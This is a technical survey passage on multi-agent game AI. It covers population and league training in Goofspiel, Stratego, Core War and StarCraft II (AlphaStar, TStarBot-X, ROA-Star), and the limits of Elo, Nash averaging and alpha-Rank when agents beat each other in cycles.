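The benefit of a diversity bonus seems to depend on the rest of the method. In the Goofspiel comparison, the bonus lowered population exploitability from 0.230 to 0.149 when agents trained against an even mixture of their predecessors. When they trained against the equilibrium mixture, exploitability was 0.211 with the bonus and 0.193 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. League training, the approach behind AlphaStar, gets variety differently, by training some agents only to find weaknesses in others.

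### How large a population must be

*Population training*, in which an agent faces a stored set of different opponents, is easily confused with *population-based training*, a tuning method that Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017. In the tuning method, many copies of a network train in parallel with different settings, such as the learning rate. From time to time, the weaker networks copy the parameters of the stronger ones and try slightly altered settings. This copying tends to make the population more alike, and the method also works on problems with no opponent. A project can use both, but a report of "population-based training" doesn't by itself mean that the agent faced varied opponents.

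Czarnecki and colleagues asked how many opponents it takes to stop the cycling. Their first result covers an idealised game whose strategies form layers. Every member of a higher layer beats every member of a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. Training keeps a fixed number of agents and repeatedly replaces one with a newcomer that beats all of them. The newcomer can't come from a lower layer than the strongest stored agent. If the population can hold that entire layer, eventually no strategy in the layer beats every stored agent, and the next newcomer must come from a higher layer. A population the size of the largest layer is therefore always enough, and a smaller one is enough if training starts above that layer.

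In the earlier example, where a champion beats A, B and C, training with one stored agent can circle through A, C and B forever. If A and B are both stored, a newcomer must beat both, and only the champion does. Two stored agents are enough here, although the theorem requires three. But if a newcomer only has to win on average, another copy of A qualifies because it averages 0.3 against A and B, and training might never reach the champion.

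The researchers used this weaker condition in experiments with agents sampled from their nine games. They started with the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest agent in the population with the weakest one that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in all of these games. Larger ones became stronger before getting stuck in a cycle, and above some critical size, training reached the best agents in almost every case. A purely transitive game needed a population of only one agent, and no population size was enough in the disc game.

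In practice, nobody can calculate the critical size in advance, because finding the widest layer would require searching the whole game. The spinning-top hypothesis suggests that an agent needs fewer opponents if it first learns from human games, because it then starts higher up, where the layers should be narrower. It is doubtful how far this applies to Blotto-like games, since their layers kept widening towards the top.

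### Approaching equilibrium without a population

Another family of methods uses self-play but changes the learning rule so that the loop spirals inwards. Hidden information and simultaneous moves often make random play necessary, and a learner that chases the latest best response swings from one extreme to another. *Regularisation* adds a penalty that holds it back. In magnetic mirror descent, a method that Sokota and colleagues published in 2023, each update chooses the policy that maximises

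expected payoff − α × (distance from a reference policy) − (1/η) × (distance from the current policy)

A *policy* is the agent's rule for how likely it is to choose each move. The reference policy can be completely random play. α sets how strongly the update pulls the agent's policy towards the reference policy, and η limits how far the agent's policy can move in one step.

If a player mixes agents A, B and C, and the reference is an even mixture, the updates can stop only where each agent's share is proportional to exp(payoff / α). With α = 0.1, the mixture is about 48% A, 17% B and 35% C, and the best opponent can win 0.03 per game against it. With α = 0.01, the best opponent can win about 0.002 per game. A strong pull toward the reference stabilizes learning but leaves the player slightly away from the equilibrium, so the trainer has to weaken the pull over time or move the reference.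 The advantage over fictitious play is that the trainer can use the latest policy without storing earlier ones.

DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 program for the board game Stratego, used an earlier method of this kind. The method let the policy settle, made the result the new reference and repeated the process. Stratego is a hard test because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ ways. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), DeepNash took dozens of researchers and millions of dollars of computation, and the best humans remained stronger.

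Their own program, Ataraxos, cost a few thousand dollars to train. It begins with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduces both together during training, which damps the cycling without slowing early progress. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The match ran over three weeks, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him, so the result is more informative than 20 games against unprepared opponents would be. Even so, 20 games gave him limited opportunity to find weaknesses. Ataraxos also estimates the hidden pieces and searches ahead before each move, so its training method doesn't fully explain the result.

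Rudolph and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They wrote programs that calculate exact exploitability for five games, including liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves, and ran 7,000 training runs with 350 combinations of settings. Methods based on fictitious play and PSRO did not outperform general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which make successful moves more likely. Neither did DeepNash or a method based on regret minimisation, a standard approach to poker.

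These general-purpose methods may avoid the cycling expected of self-play because they already reward some randomness and limit the size of each update, as magnetic mirror descent does. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers dismissed these methods after using too small a reward for randomness, a habit carried over from single-player problems.

This makes well-tuned self-play a sensible first method to try when building an agent, and a necessary baseline for any population method. The five games are small enough to solve exactly, though. A varied population might help more in a large strategy game, where finding an unusual strategy may be harder than mixing known ones in the right proportions.

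### Digital Red Queen

Language models offer a new way to find strategies by writing players as computer programs. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) tried this on Car Tag, a pursuit game. One version of their method kept a single program for each side, and another kept an archive of good and varied programs. Both versions produced programs that outperformed strong human designs.

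*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a programming game from 1984, to test whether a longer memory of past opponents reduces cycling. In Core War, programs called warriors fight inside the memory of a simulated computer. They take turns executing one instruction each, and try to crash their opponents by overwriting their code. Some warriors scatter harmful instructions through memory, some copy themselves, and others search for an opponent before attacking. Players already knew of cycles among such strategies.

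The method starts with one warrior and then works in rounds:

1. Ask a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write new warriors or modify existing ones.
2. Put each candidate in the same memory as the champions of previous rounds, and score it by how long it survives and how many others it outlasts.
3. Sort the candidates by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they cover, and keep the best of each type.
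4. After many repetitions, save the best warrior as the new champion and begin the next round.

Step 3 protects odd but promising designs from early elimination. When the researchers instead made all candidates compete for a single place, performance fell, especially in later rounds.

The first experiment evolved warriors for a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. For 96.3% of these human warriors, at least one evolved warrior won or tied. But the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them, which shows that training against one opponent had produced specialists.

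The main experiment had 96 runs, each with different starting warriors, and was repeated with different memory lengths. With a memory of one, each new warrior trained only against the most recent champion, much as in self-play, while a memory of ten had it train against up to ten past champions. The longer memory cut the number of three-way cycles among the champions by 77%.

Part of this reduction follows from the design. A cycle among champions requires an older one to beat a newer one, and training with a longer memory selects new champions for surviving against the older ones. The reduction was still not guaranteed, because training used battles with many warriors at once, while the researchers counted cycles in one-on-one battles. The result shows that memory reduces cycling within a line of agents, but not that Core War itself has fewer cycles than people thought.

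Warriors also became more general over the rounds, beating or tying with a larger share of 317 human warriors that they had not trained against. One reached 84.5%. But generality rose at every memory length, even a memory of one, so a changing opponent was apparently enough to broaden warriors' skill. The experiment therefore supports long memory as a way to reduce cycling more clearly than as the source of general strength.

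Warriors from separate runs gradually came to perform more similarly against the human panel, although their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues could detect this weak convergence only by combining many runs. They also trained a simple statistical model to predict a warrior's generality from its code alone. The model explained 46% of the variation and could help screen candidates before running computationally intensive battles.

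### Best responses written as code

Digital Red Queen puts all the past champions into one battle without calculating an equilibrium. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the PSRO loop and replaces only the reinforcement learning step. The method solves the payoff table for an equilibrium, then gives a language model the rules and either the source code or a summary of the opponents in that equilibrium, and the model writes a program to beat them. In the simplest version, that program joins the collection immediately. Another version tests the program first and has the model revise it up to ten times while it is losing. The most elaborate version uses AlphaEvolve, which evolves many programs in parallel.

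They ran the loop for 20 rounds on rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws, then tested the results against 43 programs from past competitions. Random play can't be exploited, but it gains nothing on average against predictable opponents, so a player must spot patterns to score well. The table shows wins minus losses per match.

| Method | Average over the 43 programs | Result against the hardest one |
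|---|---|---|
| Code, with revisions | +159.8 | −37.7 |
| Code, with AlphaEvolve | +50.5 | −25.2 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | −423.2 |
| Self-play with regret minimisation | +164.8 | −16.3 |
| Language model predicting every throw | +201.0 | −45.8 |

Writing code worked far better than PSRO with neural networks, but self-play with regret minimisation did better than either code version on both measures. People can read the code, though, and once written it needs no further calls to the language model, whereas the last method in the table needs 1,000 calls per match.

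The prompt needed to include information about the opponents. When the researchers left it out, the average result stayed high at 135.3, but the worst fell to −614.2, a drop that the average alone would not have shown.

In matches of 100 hands of Leduc poker, a simplified poker with six cards, the AlphaEvolve version averaged 49.3 against three test opponents and lost at most 4.4. PSRO with neural networks averaged 13.3 and lost up to 58.4. A near-exact equilibrium strategy averaged 39.8 and never lost on average, so the AlphaEvolve version was slightly less safe but won more from weak opponents. Two of the three opponents were very weak, since one always called and the other folded whenever it could.

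Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's training data probably included discussions of strategies for such well-known games. They also leave open whether the method would work for StarCraft II, where a description of the situation and the opponents' strategies may not fit into a prompt.

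## League training in StarCraft II

In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the level of top human players in StarCraft II through league training. It is the best-documented attempt to train an AI for a large intransitive game. Two teams at Tencent later rebuilt the league with less computing power and ran into problems with it. Several newer StarCraft II projects use language models and have no league.

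### Why the game is hard

Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, then gathers resources, constructs buildings and produces an army to destroy the opponent's buildings. A game takes about ten minutes. At each step the player chooses an action, the units to carry it out and a target. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of options at each step at about 10²⁶.

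The three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg, have different units and buildings, so a plan that works against one may fail against another. Players see only the areas around their own units and buildings, so they must send out scouts to learn what the opponent is preparing. They need to find out early because openings counter each other and the right response takes time to build. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong et al., 2020) gives the example of Mutalisks, a flying Zerg unit. Hydralisks are strong against them, but a Zerg player has to upgrade the main building and then construct another one before producing any. A player who discovers the Mutalisks late may lose before the first Hydralisk appears.

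These long build-ups also make strategies hard to discover by trial and error. An agent that fights well on the ground will do worse when it first tries flying units, and it would have to get thousands of steps right by chance before it benefited.

### Starting from human games

DeepMind began by training a network for each race to imitate human players by predicting their actions, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the ranking. It then refined the networks on 16,000 games won by very strong players. These networks already ranked above 84% of human players.

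The researchers also summarized the strategy in each recording by listing the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and what the player had during the game. During reinforcement learning, the main agents sometimes received one of these summaries and earned extra reward for following it. Training also penalized agents for departing from the imitator's action probabilities, and this penalty kept human styles of play from disappearing.

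In a simplified version of the training, agents trained without any human data reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. The imitator alone scored 936, and agents trained by reinforcement learning with every use of human data scored 1,540.

### Who plays whom

Twelve agents trained in parallel, four for each race. Each race had a main agent, which DeepMind wanted to use, a main exploiter, which trained to beat the main agents, and two league exploiters, which trained to find strategies that would beat every opponent in the league. The system periodically stored a frozen copy of each agent, called a player, as an opponent for later training.

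| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponents** | 35% current main agents, 50% all stored players, 15% old main agents that they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Current main agents, plus older versions when they win under 20% | All stored players |
| **When the system stores a copy** | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every stored player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
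| **Reset to the human imitator** | Never | After every stored copy | After a quarter of stored copies |

If a main agent has no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to face, it spends the 15% on self-play.

Suppose a main exploiter finds an early attack that beats all three main agents in 75% of games. The system stores a frozen copy and resets the exploiter, so that it looks for something else instead of refining the same attack. The stored copy stays among the main agents' opponents, so they have to learn to stop the attack and can't later forget how. Because nobody will use the exploiter itself, it can rely entirely on one attack and ignore its own weaknesses.

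Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Each of the twelve agents used 32 TPUs, Google's processors for machine learning, and played 16,000 games at once. Han and colleagues calculate that 2 billion steps took about 12 hours, so a main exploiter had at most about a day to find a weakness before starting again.

### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Fictitious play picks every stored opponent equally often, which wastes many games on opponents that the agent nearly always beats. AlphaStar's league used *prioritised fictitious self-play*, which picks difficult opponents more often:

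probability of playing B = f(chance of beating B) / (sum of f(chance of beating C) over all stored opponents C)

The usual weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against an opponent and a larger p gives the hardest opponents a larger share of the games. If the agent beats three stored opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, their weights with p = 1 are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. These add up to 1.4, so the hardest opponent gets 0.8 / 1.4 = 57% of the games.

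| Weighting | Beaten 90% of the time | Beaten 50% | Beaten 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 − x | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| (1 − x)² | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| x(1 − x) | 18% | 50% | 32% |

The last weighting favours opponents of similar strength. The league used it for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling, because an agent learns little from losing every game.

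The difference grows with the size of the league. Suppose an agent beats 99 stored players 90% of the time and one exploiter only 20% of the time. With equal shares, the exploiter would get 1% of the games, so the agent could keep losing to it and still have a high average win rate. The exploiter's share rises to 7% with p = 1 and 39% with p = 2. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as moving from optimising the average result towards optimising the worst-case result, which matters more in a highly intransitive game.

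### Testing the parts separately

In smaller experiments with only Protoss agents on a single map, DeepMind compared ways of choosing opponents. For each method, the table shows the agent's rating against a fixed panel of test agents, and its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against the past |
|---|---|---|
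| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half prioritised past | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained by self-play were almost as strong on average as those trained by the best method, but they forgot how to beat some of their earlier versions. Training only against past versions prevented this but produced much weaker agents. Prioritising some past versions, instead of playing them all equally often, raised the rating by 130 points but had little effect on forgetting. DeepMind didn't test self-play combined with equal play against past versions, so prioritisation may matter less when half the games are self-play.

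Adding main exploiters to the mixed method raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning 67% of games against the version without exploiters under the paper's rating formula, or 84% under the usual Elo formula. DeepMind also compared entire leagues by having each play its equilibrium mixture of agents. The league scored 6% without exploiters, 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds.

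These gains may overstate the value of exploiters. The test panel included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, so agents that had trained with league exploiters had practised against similar opponents. Exploiters also need their own computing power. Han and colleagues suspect that the main agent would have gained about as much by playing the same number of games against itself and its past versions instead of against league exploiters, but they didn't test this.

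The full training run gives some evidence that the main agents weren't cycling through the same strategies. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three players beats the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3,000,000 cycles that involved at least one exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone. This gap is partly because most of the stored players were exploiters. If about 260 of the 900 players were main agents, as Han and colleagues' estimates imply, about one in 40 trios with an exploiter formed a cycle, compared with one in 14,000 trios of main agents. The equilibrium of the league also put most of its weight on recent players. One player, for example, entered the equilibrium on day 20 and had dropped out by day 25, when newer agents dominated it.

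But these measures cover only strategies that agents in the league had found, so DeepMind also trained agents to follow 17 human strategies and kept them out of the league. The main agents beat a growing share of these held-out agents as training went on.

Main exploiters became less successful over time. Vinyals and colleagues took this to mean that the main agents were becoming more robust. The decline could also mean that the exploiters were no longer good enough to find the remaining weaknesses, since they repeatedly restarted from the human imitator while the main agents continued to improve.

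### The ladder test

DeepMind tested AlphaStar against people on Battle.net, the game's official online ladder, which matches players with opponents of similar rating. The final agents played 30 games with each race.

| Race | Games won | Rating | Share of ranked players below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

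All three agents reached Grandmaster, the highest league, among about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. A rating based on thirty games has a standard error of roughly 130 points, but even if the Zerg agent's true rating were two standard errors lower, the agent would still rank above 99.5% of players.

The agents played under limits meant to make the contest fair. They saw the map through a movable camera, could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, and had a delay of about 110 milliseconds between seeing and acting. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who advised DeepMind and is an author of the paper, said that the agent had "excellent and precise control" but didn't feel superhuman. He found that, like a person, it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places at once. In December 2018, an earlier version had beaten Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz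 "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to none each. That version had no camera limit, and Wünsch wasn't playing his usual race. A prototype with a camera then lost to Komincz.

The ladder was a good test of strength against players who didn't know whom they were facing. AlphaStar played on anonymous accounts, and in the final test DeepMind spread the games over several accounts to avoid recognition. Opponents therefore had few chances to learn its habits and adapt. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test didn't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if opponents played it repeatedly.

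The test also used a single version of the game and agents that had stopped learning. Blizzard, the game's developer, changed the set of ladder maps a few weeks before the test. DeepMind didn't retrain the agents, and had them play only on the four maps that were in both sets. The results therefore don't measure AlphaStar's adaptation lag after a change of maps or rules.

### How AlphaStar lost

DeepMind published recordings of AlphaStar's ladder games, and both Tencent teams studied them. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) report that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds armed towers near the enemy's base early in the game. The researchers attribute these losses to poor scouting, since AlphaStar rarely sent units to see what its opponent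 was doing. Han and colleagues describe a game in which a human's worker disappeared into the unseen part of the map. AlphaStar seemed to lose track of the worker, and lost to an attack with defensive structures and workers.

The loss to a cannon rush is revealing because DeepMind gives that strategy as an example of those in its held-out test. An agent that has learned the cannon rush may be a much weaker opponent than a person who is good at it, so success against a panel of agents imitating such strategies is only weak evidence of success against people who use them.

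AlphaStar's play was also sometimes narrow. In all its published Zerg-versus-Zerg games, it built its army from only four unit types. Han and colleagues suggest that it may have failed to explore alternatives or that the best play in this match-up needs little variety. The final Zerg agent won five of its six ladder games against Zerg opponents, so the narrow style worked, at least against people who hadn't prepared for it.

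### TStarBot-X

Han and colleagues tested whether league training would work with fewer resources. They trained only Zerg agents on one map, using 288 graphics processors, and the league learned at about a fiftieth of AlphaStar's speed. They first copied AlphaStar's design, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Within five days, nearly all the agents were building the same five types of unit, most of them available early in the game. An earlier attempt had run for over 20 days with a similar result.

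Part of the problem was that the exploiters had too little time to train. Giving them as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days between resets. With fewer steps, they were too weak to challenge the main agent, which never reset and pulled further ahead as training went on. Playing only Zerg against Zerg probably also reduced the variety.

Han and colleagues responded by giving exploiters better starting points. They trained six additional imitators on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, such as Mutalisks or an immediate attack with workers. They also replaced the league exploiters with three new roles:

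- **Specific exploiters** start from one of the six specialised imitators.
- **Evolutionary exploiters** continue from whichever past version does best against the main agent.
- **Adaptive evolutionary exploiters** continue from a version that beats the main agent in 20% to 50% of games. They stay within its reach, so it can learn from them.

Agents also earned a bonus in training for following hand-written rules at a few critical moments, for example by preparing Hydralisks after seeing flying enemies.

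Agents in the new league used a much wider range of units. After 33 days, the main agent beat nearly all of the 117 stored agents more than half the time. It also won every game against a player from the Diamond league, and beat two players from the higher Master league 5–0 and 4–1. It lost the one game because it couldn't deal with Lurkers, Zerg units that attack from underground. Unlike the final AlphaStar, it had no camera limit.

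The published comparison between the copy of AlphaStar's league and the new league covers the units and buildings that agents made. It shows that AlphaStar's league can lose its variety when trained with less compute. Because it leaves out win rates, it doesn't show how much of the final agent's strength came from the new roles.

Training against exploiters also gave the main agent a bad habit. For a while, it built defences against flying units whenever opponents walled off their own base, even with no sign of an air attack. It had learned to do this because a strong exploiter in the league at that time followed its wall with Mutalisks, which are flying units.

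### ROA-Star

Huang and colleagues made their own copy of AlphaStar and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. This supports the explanation that exploiters in DeepMind's league succeeded less often over time because they failed to find the main agent's remaining weaknesses. Huang and colleagues suspected that an exploiter searching freely was unlikely to find a weakness in a strong opponent. Their program, ROA-Star, therefore gives most exploiters a specific strategy to pursue, chosen from 193 strategies in human games.

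At each reset, an exploiter has a 50% chance of starting from the human imitator with a strategy that the main agent has trouble carrying out. Its task is then to find gaps in the main agent's strategic knowledge. It has a 30% chance of starting as a copy of the current main agent and perfecting one of that agent's most successful strategies. In the remaining 20% of resets, it becomes a free exploiter like those in AlphaStar.

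AlphaStar rewarded agents for overall similarity to a given strategy, so an agent could earn much of the reward by building the common units and skipping the crucial ones. ROA-Star's explorative exploiters earn reward only up to their first mistake, and extra training pushes them towards the correct next item. In tests on six unusual build orders, exploiters that had done everything else correctly also completed the last item 50% to 80% of the time, but never did so with AlphaStar's reward.

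ROA-Star's second addition is *opponent modelling*. A network trained on human games estimates the opponent's hidden units, buildings and research from what is visible, and the agent receives these estimates as an extra input. The agent also earns a reward when the estimates improve, which encourages scouting. After five days of training, opponent modelling raised the win rate against a strategy built around Stalkers, a Protoss ground unit, from 22% to 52%. Against three other strategies, the gain was 6 to 10 percentage points.

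Huang and colleagues then compared the complete method with their own copy of AlphaStar after training both for ten days on equal hardware. Each main agent played 100 games against every stored player from both leagues.

| | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Worst win rate | 1% | 44% |

The copy played respectably on average, but one opponent beat it almost every time. This is good evidence that ROA-Star's additions, taken together, help, though it doesn't show how DeepMind's original agent would have done after 44 days with more hardware. The paper claims to save "orders of magnitude" in resources, but by its own figures ROA-Star's main agent trained for 44 billion steps, compared with about 190 billion for AlphaStar's.

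The human test suited an intransitive game better than the ladder did, because the players had time and encouragement to look for weaknesses. Three professionals, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss players, each played 20 games against the final ROA-Star agent, which had trained for 50 days. They could watch recordings between games and had a week's break in the middle. ROA-Star drew 10–10 with two of them and beat the third 12–8. It also won three of five games against the second-ranked Protoss player.

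Huang and colleagues conclude that the professionals never found a strategy that beat the agent consistently. But ROA-Star was ahead of all three early on, and its win rate fell as they learned more about it. It finished level with two of them after twenty games, so it must have lost most of the later games against those two. The results don't show where the decline would have stopped. All the games were Protoss against Protoss on one map.

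### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the team battle game Dota 2, reached a high level without exploiters. It played about 80% of its training games against its current version and the rest against past versions. Vinyals and colleagues report that it beat a professional team and 99.4% of online players.

OpenAI simplified some of the rules and restricted the choice of characters, which probably removed some of the counter-strategies that a league is meant to find. It also used an enormous amount of hardware, which Han and colleagues put at 1,536 graphics processors and 172,800 processor cores. Its success shows that a program can beat strong players in a complex game without exploiters, but it doesn't show whether exploiters would have made the program harder to exploit.

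### StarCraft II with language models

Recent projects have tried to get good play from language models without training a league. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) adds a model that predicts the results of an action before the agent takes it. This raised win rates by 15% to 30% against three levels of the game's built-in computer opponents. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-6 to plan occasionally and a faster model to choose each action. The system won both of its games against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat, and lost its only game at the next level, where the opponent sees more of the map.

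In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) asked coding agents to write a complete StarCraft II program from an empty file. The finished program plays without calling a language model. Programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote in three separate sessions won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games against the strongest cheating opponent. Programs written by the previous generation of models had won none.

One of these programs then won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels of built-in opponent, which suggests that these opponents differ mainly in strength. If a program that beats the hardest one also beats nearly all the others, the built-in opponents are a poor test of whether it can handle cycles. AlphaStar's Protoss imitator beat the strongest non-cheating opponent in 96% of games before league training began. A better test would have agents play each other, which the benchmark in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025)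 makes possible for all three races.

### Which parts of the design have support

The case for using human data is the strongest. Without it, DeepMind's agents played worse than a very easy computer opponent, and both Tencent teams relied on it for varied play. Human data may matter less in games where random exploration finds good strategies more easily.

Good evidence also supports keeping past versions among the opponents. In DeepMind's comparison, doing so raised the lowest win rate against past versions from 46% to 71% without reducing average strength, and a longer memory of past opponents reduced cycling in Core War. Self-play should still make up a large share of the games, because agents that trained only against past versions were much weaker.

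Exploiters probably help, but only if they can keep up with the main agent. A team with a small budget would do better to give its exploiters varied starting points and specific goals than to copy AlphaStar's reset schedule. The team should also check throughout training that newly reset exploiters can still win.

Little evidence supports the exact numbers in AlphaStar's design, such as the 35/50/15 split of opponents or the 70% threshold for storing an exploiter. TStarBot-X's main agent used 25% self-play and 60% prioritised games, and nobody has published a comparison of the two splits. The StarCraft II teams also didn't compare a full league with carefully tuned self-play using the same total compute, a baseline that is needed given Rudolph and colleagues' results.

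## Ranking agents that beat each other in circles

A team that has trained dozens of agents eventually has to say which one is best. The usual method is to give each agent an Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of j − rating of i) / 400))

After each game, both players' ratings change:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted chance)

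After each game, Elo changes an agent's rating by K times the difference between the result and the agent's predicted probability of winning. The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so a surprising win earns more points than an expected one. K is usually 16 or 32. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that if every pair plays equally often, the ratings settle at values where each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

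### Elo and the copied agent

Fitting Elo to the three-agent table puts A 47 points above B, and B 47 points above C. These ratings predict that A wins 57% of its games against B and 63% against C, but A actually wins 80% against B and 40% against C. Elo matches A's average win rate of 60% across the two opponents but wrongly predicts that A is the favourite against C.

Now suppose someone enters a second copy of C. The two copies break even against each other, and A, B and C play exactly as before. A now has two opponents it usually loses to, and B has two it usually beats. A's average win rate drops from 60% to 53%, while B's rises from 50% to 60%. B now leads A by 36 Elo points.

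| Match | True win rate | Elo with A, B and C | Elo with a second C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | 57% | 45% |
| B against C | 80% | 57% | 62% |
| A against C | 40% | 63% | 58% |

With the second C, Elo gets the favourite wrong in two of the three match-ups.

The order of the ratings can be worked out without fitting them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem that scores of this kind always rank candidates by their average win rate against the field. Changing the field, for example by adding near-copies of one candidate, can therefore change the order. The paper is mainly about training language models on human votes, where near-copies are common because a model may phrase the same answer in many ways. They are also common among game-playing agents, because a league stores hundreds of agents from the same training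 run and AI companies release several sizes of each model. A company could raise its agent's rating by entering many copies of an agent that its own agent beats.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) show in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that Elo can also misrank agents when there is no cycle. Suppose player 1 wins 60% of its games against each of players 2 and 3, and player 2 wins 95% of its games against player 3. Player 1 is the favourite against both opponents but averages only 60%. Player 2 averages 67.5% because it beats player 3 so often, so Elo ranks it first.

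Copies of an agent can make Elo's predicted win rates less accurate in transitive games too. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the first agent beats the second 55% of the time, the second beats the third 52% of the time, and the first beats the third 90% of the time. Elo predicts that the first agent will beat the third 78% of the time when there is one copy of each agent, but only 63% of the time when there are ten copies of the second.

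### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging* to deal with copies. It scores each agent by its average payoff against the equilibrium mixture instead of against the whole field:

score of i = sum over all agents j of [equilibrium share of j × payoff(i, j)]

If there are several equilibria, the method uses the most even one, as Nash clustering does. The equilibrium of 3/7 A, 1/7 B and 3/7 C gives all three agents a score of zero. Balduzzi and colleagues use log-odds instead of plain payoffs, which changes the shares slightly but not the scores. If a second copy of C enters, the two copies split C's 3/7 and every score stays at zero.

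The three agents are equal in the sense that none of them is safe to use alone, but rating them equal helps little when someone has to choose one. The method also doesn't show how agents below the top compare. If the champion and the beginner from the earlier example are added to the table, the equilibrium consists of the champion alone, so A, B, C and the beginner all score −1.

A tiny change in one win rate can also make the scores jump. Suppose C beat A in only 51% of games instead of 60%. All three agents would still score zero. If C's win rate fell to 49%, A would beat both others and become the whole equilibrium, and B's score would drop to −0.6 even though only the match between A and C had changed. With win rates this close to 50%, chance could easily decide which of these results a tester sees. The mixture is less fragile than the scores. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium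 calculated from slightly wrong payoffs can lose only slightly under the true ones.

The same approach works for agents that perform tasks instead of playing each other. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games, with an imaginary opponent choosing the hardest mixture of games. The human tied for first place with the best programs. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that programs had seemed better than humans because many of the games suited programs and few tested specifically human skills. Lanctot and colleagues object that the imaginary opponent may pick only a few tasks and ignore the other data. They add that the method needs comparable scores for every task, and that the result can depend heavily on which agents are included.

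### α-Rank

*α-Rank* (2019) replaces the equilibrium with a model of evolution. Imagine a population of m players who all use the same agent. Occasionally one of them tries a different agent, and players tend to copy whoever does better. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) gives the newcomer's chance of taking over the whole population as

(1 − e^(−α × advantage)) / (1 − e^(−α × m × advantage))

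The advantage is how much better the newcomer does than the agent in use, and α sets how strongly players favour the better of the two. An agent's score is the share of time the population spends using it in the long run.

When the advantage is taken from the payoff table and α = 1, a population of 50 players spends about 55% of its time on A and 22% each on B and C. A lasts longest because only C beats it, and C's narrow advantage gives it just an 18% chance of taking over, compared with 45% when A challenges B or B challenges C. With a very large α, any agent that wins on average is almost certain to take over, so the margins no longer matter and the population spends a third of its time on each agent.

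Whether A comes first or ties therefore depends on α. The theory behind the method applies when α is large, and *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for games research, suggests trying a range of values.

α-Rank doesn't solve the problem of copies. With a large α, a second C makes newcomers that beat A twice as common, so the population leaves A twice as quickly. The shares become 20% for A, 40% for B and 20% for each copy of C. B comes out on top, as it did with Elo.

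α-Rank's main advantage is that it works for games with many players or without a strict winner and loser, where finding a Nash equilibrium can be impractical.

### Several numbers per agent

Another remedy is to give each agent more than one number. Bertrand and colleagues' *disc rating* uses two, u and v:

log-odds that i beats j = u(i) × v(j) − v(i) × u(j)

For example, A could have the ratings (1, 0), B (0, 1.39) and C (−1, −0.41). C's log-odds of beating A are then (−1 × 0) − (−0.41 × 1) = 0.41, which is a 60% chance of winning. The same formula gives A an 80% chance against B, and B an 80% chance against C, so the ratings reproduce the whole table. Two numbers per agent are enough for any table of three agents, as long as no win rate is 0% or 100%. If every agent has v = 1, the formula reduces to the difference between two ratings, as in Elo.

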